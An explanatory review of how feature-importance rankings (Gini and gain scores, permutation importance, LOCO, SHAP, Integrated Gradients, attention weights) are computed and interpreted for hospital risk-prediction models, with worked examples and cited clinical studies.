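# Feature-importance explanations for clinical risk prediction in hospitals

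## Hospital risk models and the rankings used to explain them

A clinical risk model uses the data a hospital has recorded about a patient to estimate the probability of a future event, such as death, a move to intensive care, sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) or an unplanned return within 30 days of going home. Most hospitals in the United States now run at least one such model in their electronic record system. Researchers who build these models often add a feature-importance ranking, which lists the input variables, or features, in order of how much they mattered. The ranking is meant to help a doctor judge whether to act on a risk estimate of, say, 24 percent by showing what it is based on. Researchers now compute these rankings routinely, but there is little evidence that they improve decisions.

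### From the record to a score

*From compute to care* (Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues, 2022) describes CHARTwatch, an early warning system on the general internal medicine ward of St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto. It predicts death in hospital or transfer to intensive care. Every hour, a script pulls age, sex, laboratory results and vital signs for every patient on the ward, about 84 on an average day, and the model sorts them into high, medium and low risk. When the model newly labels a patient high risk, the system sends an alert to the phones of the ward's doctors and the charge nurse, who runs the shift. Charge nurses also get an email twice a day with every patient's risk group, which they use to match the sickest patients with the more experienced nurses. The palliative care team gets a daily list of newly high-risk patients.

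Clinicians had told the developers that they could accept two false alerts for each true one. In the first 19 months, about one in four alerted patients died or went to intensive care, so there were about three false alerts for each true one. A resident deciding whether to examine a patient now and a nurse planning the next twelve hours use the same score for different decisions, so a list of reasons that helps one may not help the other.

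Like most of these systems, CHARTwatch works on tabular data, with one row per patient and time window and one column per feature. The timing of the prediction matters as much as the features. CHARTwatch produces a score every hour, while a readmission model runs when the patient is about to leave. Some published models cannot make a usable prediction at any point. *Explainable Machine Learning for Sepsis Outcome Prediction* (Muşat, Bunea and colleagues, 2026) describes models that predict death in 12,286 hospitalizations for sepsis in Bucharest, the best of which was very good at separating patients who died from those who left alive. But each laboratory value in that model was an average over the whole hospital stay. That average is available only after the stay ends, when the outcome is already known, so a doctor could not calculate the same score on day two. The model's feature ranking,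 which gives a prominent place to eosinophils (a type of white blood cell), may still interest sepsis researchers.

Two common measures of accuracy are AUROC and calibration. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the model gives a patient who has the event a higher risk than one who does not; 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which events occur, so that among patients with a predicted risk of 20 percent, about 20 in every 100 should have the event. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, point out that dividing every predicted probability by 100 would leave AUROC unchanged, even though high-risk patients would then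 appear safe. They also argue that no AUROC, however high, is enough to make a model useful, because it doesn't reflect the consequences of missed cases and false alarms. Other measures, such as net benefit, do.

### Why some models cannot be read directly

Logistic regression, the traditional method, multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The sum is the log-odds of the event (the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that it happens to the probability that it does not), which a formula converts into a probability. Anyone can see from the weight on a feature, such as earlier admissions, whether it raises or lowers the predicted risk and how strongly.

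Boosted trees do not give each feature a single weight. A decision tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient had more than two admissions last year or takes more than ten drugs. Each path through the questions ends in a "leaf" that holds a number. Boosting builds hundreds of trees in sequence, fitting each new one to the errors left by the earlier ones, and the prediction is the sum of the numbers from all of them. The early warning score eCARTv5, which Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025) validated in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, is a boosted-tree model. A person could read any one tree in a minute, but the same feature appears in many trees at different cut-offs, and its effect in each place depends on the answers to the questions above it.

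A neural network passes the features through layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a non-linear function to it, and the last unit outputs the risk. COMPOSER, the sepsis model in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*, works this way. Its weights can all be inspected, but past the first layer each one applies to a mixture of features, so no single weight is the weight for lactate or for age.

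An interpretable risk model can sometimes predict as well as an opaque one. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes an additive model in which each feature has its own curve that anyone can plot and inspect, along with a few terms for pairs of features. For predicting death from pneumonia, it reached an AUROC of 0.857, against 0.849 for a boosting method and 0.843 for logistic regression. For 30-day readmission, it tied with boosting at 0.783, against 0.752 for logistic regression. A hospital using such a model has much less need for a separate method to explain it.

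Dong, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *What Is Missing in Surgical Risk Stratification and Outcome Prediction*, reviewed 190 studies that predicted surgical outcomes from hospital records. Random forests, which average many trees, appeared in 115 of them, neural networks in 77 and the boosted-tree program XGBoost in 64. Only 56 studies (29.5 percent) used any explanation method. Of those, 26 used SHAP, a family of methods that divides the difference between a prediction and a baseline among the features, and 16 used feature-importance scores produced when the trees are built. Only 39 of the 190 studies reported calibration. The search ended in June 2023 and covered published research, so current hospital practice may differ.

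### What an explanation looks like

A global explanation describes the model across all patients, and a local explanation describes its prediction for one patient. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a local example in which the average risk is 10 percent and the patient's is 15 percent, because age adds 2 points, blood pressure adds 4 and current medication subtracts 1.

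*An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* (Adisa, 2026) uses 415,231 adult admissions from MIMIC-IV, a public collection of de-identified records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Of these admissions, 18 percent led to an unplanned return within 30 days. The models predict these returns from 26 features, including age, insurance, length of stay and the number of admissions in the previous 12 months, but no laboratory results. On the 62,285 most recent admissions, logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.675, and two boosted-tree programs, XGBoost and LightGBM, reached 0.696 and 0.689.

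Adisa explained the LightGBM model, which has 300 trees with up to 63 leaves each, and argued for it based on its calibration. The evidence is a Brier score (the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, where lower is better) of 0.146, which is only slightly better than the 0.148 from predicting 18 percent for every patient. The table gives SHAP values for the top six features in the global ranking, next to one patient's contributions.

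| Feature | Average size of contribution, all test patients | One patient's value | Contribution for that patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions in past 12 months | 0.0850 | 2 | +0.1223 |
| Number of medications | 0.0197 | 15 | −0.0271 |
| Number of diagnoses | 0.0182 | 9 | −0.0039 |
| Length of stay (days) | 0.0138 | 3.77 | −0.0046 |
| Number of procedures | 0.0108 | 2 | +0.0045 |
| Age | 0.0067 | 57 | +0.0037 |

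Globally, earlier admissions carry more than four times the weight of the next feature. For the single patient, Adisa draws a bar chart of each feature's contribution, in log-odds, with bars pointing up or down from a baseline. The baseline of −1.2554 corresponds to a risk of about 22 percent. The ten contributions listed add up to roughly +0.09, which brings the risk to about 24 percent. Adisa would flag anyone above 22.85 percent, so this patient is flagged, but without the contribution from earlier admissions the risk would be just under 22 percent. A chart with one very tall bar can look dramatic even when the prediction has moved by less than two percentage points.

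The patient's second bar points the other way, with 15 medications lowering the risk. Over all patients, Adisa lists a higher number of medications as raising it, but 15 is presumably not many for people leaving this hospital. Global rankings average over such differences between patients, and they also drop the plus and minus signs because they average only the sizes of the contributions.

Nothing the ward does before discharge can change the top-ranked feature, the patient's number of earlier admissions. Adisa calls this predictor "directly actionable" through outreach and telehealth follow-up, and a hospital could offer those services to people with many earlier admissions. But the ranking is not evidence that the services would keep these people out of hospital, and Adisa has not tested the explanations with clinicians. Adisa also describes a hypothetical patient whose high creatinine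 (a sign of kidney trouble) prompts a referral to a kidney specialist, but this model could not produce that explanation because creatinine is not among its features.

The pattern also appears outside Boston. Caruana and colleagues show a patient with a predicted readmission risk of 93 percent whose four largest contributions are all counts of earlier hospital visits. Other models, however, rank factors that staff control near the top. *Construction and internal validation of a machine learning model* describes a model of readmission after hip surgery whose three leading features are albumin before the operation (a blood protein that tends to be low in poorly nourished patients), temperature on arrival in the recovery room and the duration of warming during surgery. A surgical team can warm a patient for longer, but it is still unclear whether that would prevent readmissions. Patients who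 got less warming may have differed in other ways, and Padmanabhan and colleagues warn that SHAP values reflect associations in the model and not necessarily causes.

### Three questions about a ranking

Someone who asks whether a ranking is right may mean any of three things.

A feature ranking can be judged on faithfulness, meaning how well it describes what the fitted model does, and on population importance, meaning how much each feature helps predict the outcome among patients, whatever model is fitted. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, stress that a ranking can be faithful and still misstate population importance. For example, pneumonia patients are at higher risk when they are very cold or very hot. A model that can fit only a straight-line relationship between temperature and risk might give temperature a weight close to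 zero. A ranking with temperature at the bottom would then be faithful to the model but would understate how much temperature helps predict risk among patients.

A feature-importance ranking is clinically useful if seeing it improves clinicians' decisions or patients' outcomes. Accuracy does not establish usefulness, even for the risk score itself. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show that a model can keep good discrimination and calibration after a hospital starts using it and still harm patients. If a low predicted chance of survival leads doctors to withhold treatment, the deaths that follow make the prediction look correct.

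The best-known hospital case in which the three answers differ dates from the mid-1990s, when researchers on a University of Pittsburgh project wanted to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (1995), Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues worked with the records of 14,199 adults, about 11 percent of whom died. According to Caruana and colleagues, one of the project's methods produced if-then rules, including the rule that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

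The rule that asthma lowered a pneumonia patient's risk of death described the model accurately, because the model consisted of such rules. It was also true of the patients in the data. People with asthma who arrived with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. But the rule was dangerous for deciding whom to admit. The data covered only admitted patients, so "low risk" meant low risk with hospital care. Ambrosino and colleagues explicitly state that a model built on these records assumes patients who do well in hospital would do no worse at home. That is very probably false for someone with asthma, though the harm is inferred, since nobody sent such patients home to find out.

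The project's neural networks were more accurate than logistic regression, with an AUROC of 0.86 against 0.77 on one of its datasets, but the team still chose logistic regression. It had picked up the same asthma pattern, but they could correct it by changing one weight from negative to positive, or to zero. They could have patched the neural networks for asthma too, for instance by retraining without those patients, but they worried about other patterns that the networks might contain and nobody could see. That worry looks justified in hindsight, because when Caruana and colleagues fitted their additive model to the same records two decades later, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, and they suspected the same cause. In a later interview with NCMJ, the North Carolina Medical Journal, Caruana gave a practitioner's estimate that every model trained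 on medical data has picked up about half a dozen such patterns, which are true in the data but "wrong given what you want to use the model for".

The readable rule helped the developers, who had the time to study the whole model and the medical knowledge to see that the rule was absurd. An emergency doctor with one patient and one chart has less opportunity to do this. The rule also showed whether asthma raised or lowered the predicted risk, which mattered because a global ranking by size alone could have listed asthma only as an important feature for pneumonia deaths. A doctor who knows how dangerous that combination is would probably have accepted such a ranking.

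## How the rankings are calculated for tree models and neural networks

Adisa's ranking of readmission features came from SHAP. Another method could have ranked the same features differently for the same model and patients, because each method measures a different quantity.

### Scores from the splits in a tree

Software that builds a decision tree chooses each question by how well it separates patients who had the event from those who did not. Random forests usually measure this with Gini impurity, which is $2p(1-p)$ for a group of patients with event rate $p$. It is 0 when everyone or no one in the group had the event and peaks at 0.5 when half did.

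In a group of 100 patients, 20 of whom died, impurity is 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. Suppose a tree splits them by whether lactate, a blood marker of poor oxygen supply, is above 2 mmol/L. Of the 40 patients above that level, 16 died, so their impurity is 0.48. Of the other 60, 4 died, so their impurity is about 0.124. The average, weighted by group size, is 0.4 × 0.48 + 0.6 × 0.124 ≈ 0.267, so the split reduces impurity by about 0.053.

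Lactate's score in this tree is the sum of such reductions over every split on lactate, and a random forest averages the scores of its trees:

$$\text{Importance}_j=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\;\sum_{s\,\in\,\text{splits on } j \text{ in tree } t}\frac{n_s}{n}\,\Delta_s$$

Here $T$ is the number of trees, $n$ the number of patients, $n_s$ the number who reach split $s$, and $\Delta_s$ the reduction at that split. Boosted-tree programs offer a similar score called gain, which adds up reductions in the loss (the measure of error that training minimizes). Some programs also count how often the trees use each feature.

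These scores take almost no extra computation because the software does the arithmetic during training. They rank features only for the model as a whole, not for individual patients, and they don't show whether a high value of a feature raises or lowers the predicted risk.

Split-based rankings for tree models favour features with many distinct values. Sex allows one way to divide patients into two groups. Creatinine with 80 distinct values allows 79, and the software keeps the best one, so creatinine has more chances to look useful by luck. For unordered categories, the number of possible divisions grows much faster, from 7 with 4 diagnosis codes to 524,287 with 20.

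Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007), in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, simulated 120 cases with five features, none of them related to the outcome. Over 1,000 repetitions, Gini importance was consistently higher for the continuous feature and for those with many categories. When they made the two-category feature predictive, its Gini score still did not stand out. In a similar example, *Understanding Random Forests* (2014) shows many-valued features receiving nearly three times the importance of a binary one. *Unbiased variable importance for random forests* (2020) shows the passenger's ID number ranking third in importance in the well-known table of Titanic passengers. Hospital tables have similar columns, such as admission numbers and times recorded to the minute.

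*A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2019) proves that the bias grows with the depth of the trees. Random forests usually have deep trees, so their scores are probably more biased than those of boosted models with shallow trees. Li and colleagues reduce the bias by scoring each tree on patients it was not trained on. *The revival of the Gini importance?* (Nembrini, König and Wright, 2018) offers another correction that is almost as fast to compute as the ordinary score. A paper that reports "feature importance" from a random forest without naming a correction has most likely used the biased version.

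A feature's gain can also fall when the model relies on it more, as Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) show with two small trees in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*. Tree A gives a score of 80 to patients with both fever and cough and 0 to everyone else. Tree B does the same but adds 10 for anyone with a cough, so cough matters more in B. If the four combinations of fever and cough are equally common and the loss is squared error, cough's gain falls from 800 in A to 625 in B. This happens because tree B splits on cough first, and the lower split, on fever, receives most of the gain from the combination.

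This flaw does not always change a real ranking much. In *Explanation of Machine Learning Models Using Shapley Additive Explanation*, Nohara, Matsumoto and colleagues (2021) built a boosted-tree model to predict which of 1,534 stroke patients at a hospital in Kumamoto, Japan, would leave with a significant disability. Of the top 20 features by gain, 18 were also in the top 20 by SHAP.

### Shuffling a feature or leaving it out

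Permutation importance starts from a finished model. The analyst measures its accuracy on a set of patients, preferably ones it did not train on, then shuffles one column so that each patient gets another patient's value, and measures the accuracy again:

$$\text{PI}_j = A-\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}A_j^{(r)}$$

$A$ is the original accuracy, for instance the AUROC, and $A_j^{(r)}$ is the accuracy after the $r$-th shuffle of feature $j$. If a model has an AUROC of 0.80 and shuffling lactate five times gives 0.74, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.76, lactate's importance is 0.05. Repeats matter because each shuffle is random. In simulations by Strobl and colleagues, useless features scored about zero on average, but the scores of those with many categories varied so much that one of them could rank first in a single run. They recommend repeating the calculation with several random seeds before interpreting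 the results.

Shuffling breaks the link between a feature and everything else in the record. A patient can end up with a diastolic blood pressure above the systolic, which is impossible, so the score depends partly on the model's predictions for patients who could not exist. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, found that ordinary shuffling favors correlated features, and proposed shuffling only among patients with similar values for the related features.

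Leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO, removes the column and trains the model again:

$$\text{LOCO}_j = R(\hat f_{-j})-R(\hat f)$$

$R$ is the prediction error on new patients, $\hat f$ the model with all features and $\hat f_{-j}$ the model fitted without feature $j$. Suppose a table contains both arterial and venous lactate, and the model mostly uses the arterial value. Shuffling arterial lactate would greatly increase this model's error. Under LOCO, the refitted model can use the venous value instead and lose very little accuracy, so both features may score near zero even though lactate is very important for the prediction.

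The two methods therefore suit different decisions. Permutation importance shows how much the fitted model relies on a feature. LOCO estimates what a feature adds to the others, which helps a hospital decide whether to pay for an extra blood test. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen also define a stand-alone score, the error of a constant prediction minus the error of a model that uses only feature $j$. This score can help find a cheap substitute when the full set of features is unavailable, but it can miss a useful feature. If the outcome depends on the product of two unrelated, centred measurements, each one alone predicts nothing and scores zero, while LOCO gives both a positive score.

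LOCO refits the model once for each feature, with that feature left out. Analysts often choose the model's settings once, using all the features, and keep them for every refit, as Yasenov and Adams-Cohen did. This saves time, but the settings may work less well when a feature is left out, and LOCO then counts the extra error toward that feature's importance.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payout among the players who earned it. In a risk model, the features are the players, and the payout is the difference between one patient's prediction and a baseline.

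Suppose the baseline risk is 10 percent. If the model knows only that the patient's lactate is high, the risk is 18 percent. If it knows only that the blood pressure is low, the risk is 14 percent. With both, it is 30 percent. The order in which the features arrive affects how much each one adds:

| Order | Lactate adds | Blood pressure adds |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate first | 18 − 10 = 8 | 30 − 18 = 12 |
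| Blood pressure first | 30 − 14 = 16 | 14 − 10 = 4 |
| Average | 12 | 8 |

Lactate gets 12 points and blood pressure 8, which add up to the 20 points between the baseline and the prediction. Their separate effects are 8 and 4 points. The other 8 points come from having both at once, and the Shapley value splits them equally. A chart with bars of 12 and 8 doesn't show that the combination produced 8 of the 20 points. The SHAP interaction values proposed by Lundberg and colleagues would show 8 points for lactate alone, 4 for blood pressure alone and 8 for the pair.

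With more features, the method averages over every possible order. For $M$ features the general formula is

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq \mathcal{M}\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\big]$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of all features, $S$ is a set of features that does not include $j$, and $v(S)$ is the prediction when the model knows only the features in $S$. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $j$. With two features, each of the two terms gets a weight of one half, as in the table.

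*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) sets out four conditions that only Shapley values meet. The features' contributions add up to the total difference being explained. Two features that always add the same amount get the same value. A feature that never changes anything gets zero. If a model is the sum of several smaller ones, a feature's value is the sum of its values in each. These conditions define a fair way to divide a number, but they don't address whether a doctor will find the division helpful.

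Lundberg and colleagues tested whether people find the division natural. They showed 34 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, the tree in which fever and cough together raise a risk score from 20 to 80, and asked them to divide the 60 points. The most common answer was an equal split, which is also the Shapley answer. The workers were not clinicians, and the tree had only two features that played identical roles, so this is weak evidence about hospital models.

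The exact values are difficult to compute because they require $v(S)$ for all $2^M$ subsets of the features. Adisa's model has 26 features, so there are about 67 million subsets.

### SHAP for trees

SHAP applies Shapley values to predictions. TreeSHAP, the version that Lundberg and colleagues designed for trees, avoids evaluating each of the enormous number of feature subsets separately. A small tree trained on 100 patients illustrates what it calculates. The 70 patients with normal lactate have a predicted risk of 5 percent. The tree splits the other 30, who have high lactate, by blood pressure. The predicted risk is 10 percent for the 20 with normal pressure and 40 percent for the 10 with low pressure. The patient whose prediction is being explained has high lactate and low blood pressure, so the predicted risk is 40 percent.

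TreeSHAP computes $v(S)$ by passing the patient's data down the tree. At a split on a known feature, it follows the patient's branch. At a split on an unknown feature, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training patients who took each.

With neither feature known, the predicted risk is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 20 = 9.5 percent, where 20 is the average risk on the high-lactate side. With only lactate known, it is 20 percent. With only blood pressure known, it is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 40 = 15.5 percent. Averaging each feature's contribution over the two orders in which they can be added gives 17.5 points for lactate and 13 for blood pressure, which together raise the risk from 9.5 to 40 percent.

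Evaluating the subsets one at a time would take too long for a model with hundreds of trees. TreeSHAP instead makes one pass through each tree, tracking what proportion of the subsets of each size would reach each leaf. Its running time grows with $TLD^2$, where $T$ is the number of trees, $L$ the largest number of leaves in a tree and $D$ the maximum depth. Evaluating each subset separately takes time that grows with $TL2^M$, where $M$ is the number of features. Lundberg and colleagues explained a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10, with 100 features, in 0.08 seconds. The fourth Shapley condition allows the results for separate trees to be added together.

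TreeSHAP is fast, but the training data can still bias its results. *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees* (2020) reports that SHAP values for random forests are biased, much as Gini scores are, when the calculation includes patients used to train the trees.

The leaves of a random forest hold probabilities, so its SHAP values are usually in percentage points. Boosted trees for yes-or-no outcomes normally add up log-odds, so their SHAP values are in log-odds too, and a clinician has to convert them to interpret them. A contribution of −0.3 multiplies the odds by $e^{-0.3}$, or 0.74, which is how Nohara and colleagues express the effect of a high ratio of albumin to globulin (both blood proteins) in their stroke patients. The change in probability depends on where the patient starts. A contribution of +0.5 raises a risk of 5 percent to about 8 percent but a risk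 of 50 percent to about 62 percent, so bars of equal length on two patients' charts can represent very different changes in risk.

### What replaces an unknown feature

A model usually needs a value for every feature, so the calculation needs a definition of $v(S)$ for when only the features in $S$ are known. One approach keeps the patient's known values and fills in the others from a set of background patients, ignoring correlations between features. The other accounts for correlations by averaging the prediction over patients who resemble this one on the known features. Olsen and Christensen call the results marginal and conditional Shapley values, respectively.

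The choice can change the order of the features. Suppose that 20 of the 100 patients in the tree above have low blood pressure, 10 with high lactate and 10 with normal lactate. Low blood pressure is more common among patients with high lactate (10 of 30) than among the rest (10 of 70). The table shows three calculations for the same tree and patient.

| Calculation | Risk, only lactate known | Risk, only blood pressure known | Lactate's share | Blood pressure's share |
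|---|---|---|---|---|
| TreeSHAP, using the tree's own proportions | 20% | 15.5% | 17.5 | 13 |
| Ignoring correlation | 16% | 15.5% | 15.5 | 15 |
| Respecting correlation | 20% | 22.5% | 14 | 16.5 |

When the calculation accounts for correlation, low blood pressure makes high lactate more likely, so blood pressure picks up part of lactate's effect and moves to the top of the ranking. TreeSHAP's proportions fall between the two approaches. They reflect the correlation only where one feature's split lies below the other's, so they don't reflect it when blood pressure is known and lactate is not.

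A method that accounts for correlation between features can assign importance to a feature the model never uses. Suppose a model predicts a risk of 30 percent when creatinine is high and 10 percent when it is normal, and ignores urea, another marker of kidney trouble. Half of all patients have high creatinine, as do 90 percent of those with high urea. For a patient with high levels of both, knowing only that urea is high raises the expected risk from 20 to 28 percent. The method therefore assigns 6 percentage points to creatinine and 4 to urea. A method that ignores correlation assigns all 10 points to creatinine.

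An engineer checking what the software does would want the 10 and the 0. For a doctor interested in which measurements carry information about the patient, 6 and 4 might be reasonable. In *ExplainerPFN*, Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026) call the first kind of explanation "true to the model" and the second "true to the data". A drawback of ignoring correlation is that, like shuffling, it creates combinations of values that no patient has. Padmanabhan and colleagues list the assumption of independent features as a limitation of SHAP in general, although only some ways of calculating SHAP values make that assumption. Clinical papers that report "SHAP values" do not always specify which method they used.

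SHAP values also depend on the choice of background patients. In a logistic regression, when the calculation ignores correlation between features, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between the patient's value and the background average. Suppose each extra mmol/L of lactate adds 0.4 to the log-odds, and the patient's lactate is 3 mmol/L. Against general ward patients with an average of 1.5, lactate contributes +0.6. Against intensive care patients with an average of 4, it contributes −0.4. For the same patient and model, lactate therefore appears to raise the risk with one background and lower it with the other.

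A feature's importance score is measured against a baseline, and a clinician who doesn't know the baseline can't interpret the score's sign. Padmanabhan and colleagues add that the "average" patient in the data may not resemble any typical clinical case. When a doctor is choosing which patient on a ward to see first, the other patients on that ward are probably the most useful baseline.

### Gradients and relevance in neural networks

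A neural network has no splits to count, so a simple importance score multiplies each input's value by its gradient. The gradient is how fast the output changes when that input changes slightly. This score fails when the network's response has levelled off. For example, if a model's log-odds of death rise by 0.5 for each mmol/L of lactate up to 4 and then stay flat, the gradient is zero for a patient with a lactate of 7, and lactate appears irrelevant.

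Integrated Gradients averages the gradient over the whole route from a baseline to the patient:

$$\text{IG}_j=(x_j-x'_j)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_j}\,d\alpha$$

$F$ is the network's output, $x$ the patient's values, $x'$ the baseline values and $\alpha$ the fraction of the way from baseline to patient. In the example, the route runs from the baseline lactate of 1 to the patient's 7. The gradient is 0.5 for the first half and 0 for the second, so its average is 0.25. Multiplying by the distance of 6 gives 1.5, which is how much lactate raised the log-odds. The software approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at a few dozen points along the route.

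An example with two features shows how the method divides a joint effect. A network unit adds lactate and heart rate (both rescaled so that the average patient has 0), subtracts 1, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. For a patient with a lactate of 2 and a heart rate of 1, the output is 2. Along the straight line from the average patient to this one, the unit outputs 0 for the first third of the way and then responds equally to both inputs. The average gradient is two-thirds for each, and multiplying it by the patient's values gives lactate 1.33 and heart rate 0.67.

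Shapley values with the same baseline give 1.5 and 0.5. Both pairs add up to 2, and neither is an error. They differ because Integrated Gradients moves all the features from the baseline to the patient's values together, while the Shapley calculation switches them one at a time.

The baseline causes the same difficulty here as in SHAP, with an additional problem for hospital data. Many networks receive the average in place of a missing laboratory result. If the baseline is also the average, the difference $x_j-x'_j$ is zero, and a test that nobody ordered gets no importance. The absence of an order may well have affected the prediction, but this effect can appear in the ranking only if the network has a separate input marking the value as missing.

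Deep Taylor Decomposition works backwards from the output. It starts with the network's score before conversion into a probability, then divides that amount among the units in the layer below, and repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the inputs. Lauritsen, Kristensen and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable artificial intelligence model to predict acute critical illness*, used it in an early warning system for sepsis, acute kidney injury and acute lung injury, which they developed on 163,050 Danish hospital admissions. Between the inner layers, their rule is

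$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{w_{ij}^{+}a_i}{\sum_i w_{ij}^{+}a_i}\,R_j$$

$R_j$ is the relevance that unit $j$ passes down, $a_i$ is the output of unit $i$ in the layer below, and $w_{ij}^{+}$ is the weight between them, with negative weights set to zero.

Suppose a unit receives +1.2 from a unit that responds to lactate, +0.8 from one that responds to heart rate and −0.5 from one that responds to normal blood pressure, for a total of 1.5. The rule divides this total among the positive inputs in proportion to their size, so lactate gets 0.9, heart rate 0.6 and blood pressure nothing. The explanation therefore leaves out the reassuring blood pressure. Lauritsen and colleagues chose the rule because it produces simpler charts, but a doctor deciding whether a patient can safely wait may also need to see the reasons for a lower risk.

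At the first layer they used a different rule, which divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights and does not directly use the patient's values.

The resulting chart is more detailed than a list because the system uses 24 hourly averages for each of 33 laboratory values and vital signs, and calculates a separate relevance for each average. For one patient with a 76.2 percent risk of sepsis, fast breathing, a high pulse and low albumin ranked highest. Breathing rate and pulse did not seem to be rising as the prediction time approached, but the network gave more weight to recent readings.

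Lauritsen and colleagues note that gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and a simpler backwards rule that keeps the negative contributions give identical results if the baseline is zero and the units behave like the one above but without subtracting a constant. Most hospital networks have such constants, so they don't meet these conditions.

SHAP can explain neural networks as well, without looking inside them. KernelSHAP draws a sample of feature subsets, fills in the unknown features from background patients and runs the network on each. It then fits a linear regression that predicts the network's output from which features were known. Each subset gets the weight

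$$\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|S|}\,|S|\,(M-|S|)}$$

which is largest for very small and very large subsets, and with these weights the regression coefficients are the Shapley values. Other programs draw random orders of the features and average what each feature adds.

Either way, the estimates vary from run to run. In the worked Shapley example, ten random orders might include six with lactate first, where it adds 8 points, and four with blood pressure first, where lactate adds 16. The estimate for lactate would then be 11.2, when the true value is 12. That error is harmless with two features, but in a list of fifty it can swap neighbours whose values are close.

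### Attention weights and feature masks

Some neural networks for tabular data are transformers, which turn each feature into a token (a list of numbers). An extra token collects information from all of them to make the prediction. Attention weights, which add up to 1, determine how much the extra token takes from each feature's token, so they can look like importance scores.

López-García, Bote-Curiel and colleagues (2026), in *TabOmics*, do this for a model that predicts from molecular data such as gene activity. Their score is an average of the weights:

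$$\text{Attention}_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bar{w}_{ij}$$

Here $\bar{w}_{ij}$ is the weight on feature $j$ for patient $i$, averaged over all the network's layers and attention heads (attention calculations that run in parallel), and $N$ is the number of patients receiving a prediction. Calculating the score doesn't require running the model repeatedly, which is a great advantage for tables with tens of thousands of columns.

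A large attention weight does not necessarily mean a large effect. The network multiplies the weight by the content of the token, and later layers can amplify or suppress the result. In a simplified case with one number per token, heart rate might have a weight of 0.7 and a content of 0.1, and lactate a weight of 0.3 and a content of 2. Heart rate then contributes 0.07 and lactate 0.6, so lactate contributes more despite its smaller weight. The tokens also exchange information in every layer, so the heart rate token may soon contain information about lactate as well. The weights are never negative, so they don't show whether a feature raises or lowers the predicted risk. And because they always add up to 1, some feature can get a high weight even when nothing about the patient is remarkable.

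Lotfian Delouee, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *From Latent Biomarkers to Clinical Rules*, review earlier studies of attention as an explanation and conclude that it captures part of a feature's importance but is insufficient alone. They average it with the size of gradient times input. On a heart disease table with 303 patients, they found rules in the transformer's internal representation that separated the patients with an AUROC of 0.98. When they used the combined scores to rewrite the rules in terms of ordinary clinical features, the AUROC fell to 0.72. They attribute the drop to compressing a complicated rule into two conditions. A short list of top features requires similar compression.

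TabNet, another network for tabular data, learns masks that let through only a few features at each step of its calculation. A mask value of zero means that the feature's value did not enter that step directly, but a positive value does not show how heavily the network uses the feature. The network also calculates each mask from what it has already processed, so a feature can influence the prediction by changing which other features get through.

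### From single patients to a global ranking

SHAP and Integrated Gradients produce one value per feature per patient. To get a global ranking, analysts usually average the sizes over $N$ patients:

$$I_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|\phi_j^{(i)}\big|$$

A small effect on every patient can produce a similar average to a large effect on a few. Suppose that sex moves the log-odds of death by 0.2 for every patient, up for men and down for women. Metastatic cancer, which 4 patients in 100 have, adds 1.92 for those patients and subtracts 0.08 for the rest. The mean sizes are 0.20 for sex and 0.15 for cancer, so sex ranks higher, even though cancer multiplies the odds of death by nearly seven for the patients who have it.

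Nohara and colleagues propose averaging the squares instead. In this example, that gives 0.04 for sex and 0.15 for cancer, which reverses the order. They prefer this method because, in a logistic regression with standardized features, it gives the familiar ranking by coefficient size.

How the record is divided into columns also affects the ranking. The stroke table had ten columns for a patient's ability to manage daily activities on admission, and each ranked modestly. Nohara and colleagues kept the same model but summed each patient's ten SHAP values before calculating the importance, and the group ranked second, about level with the stroke severity score.

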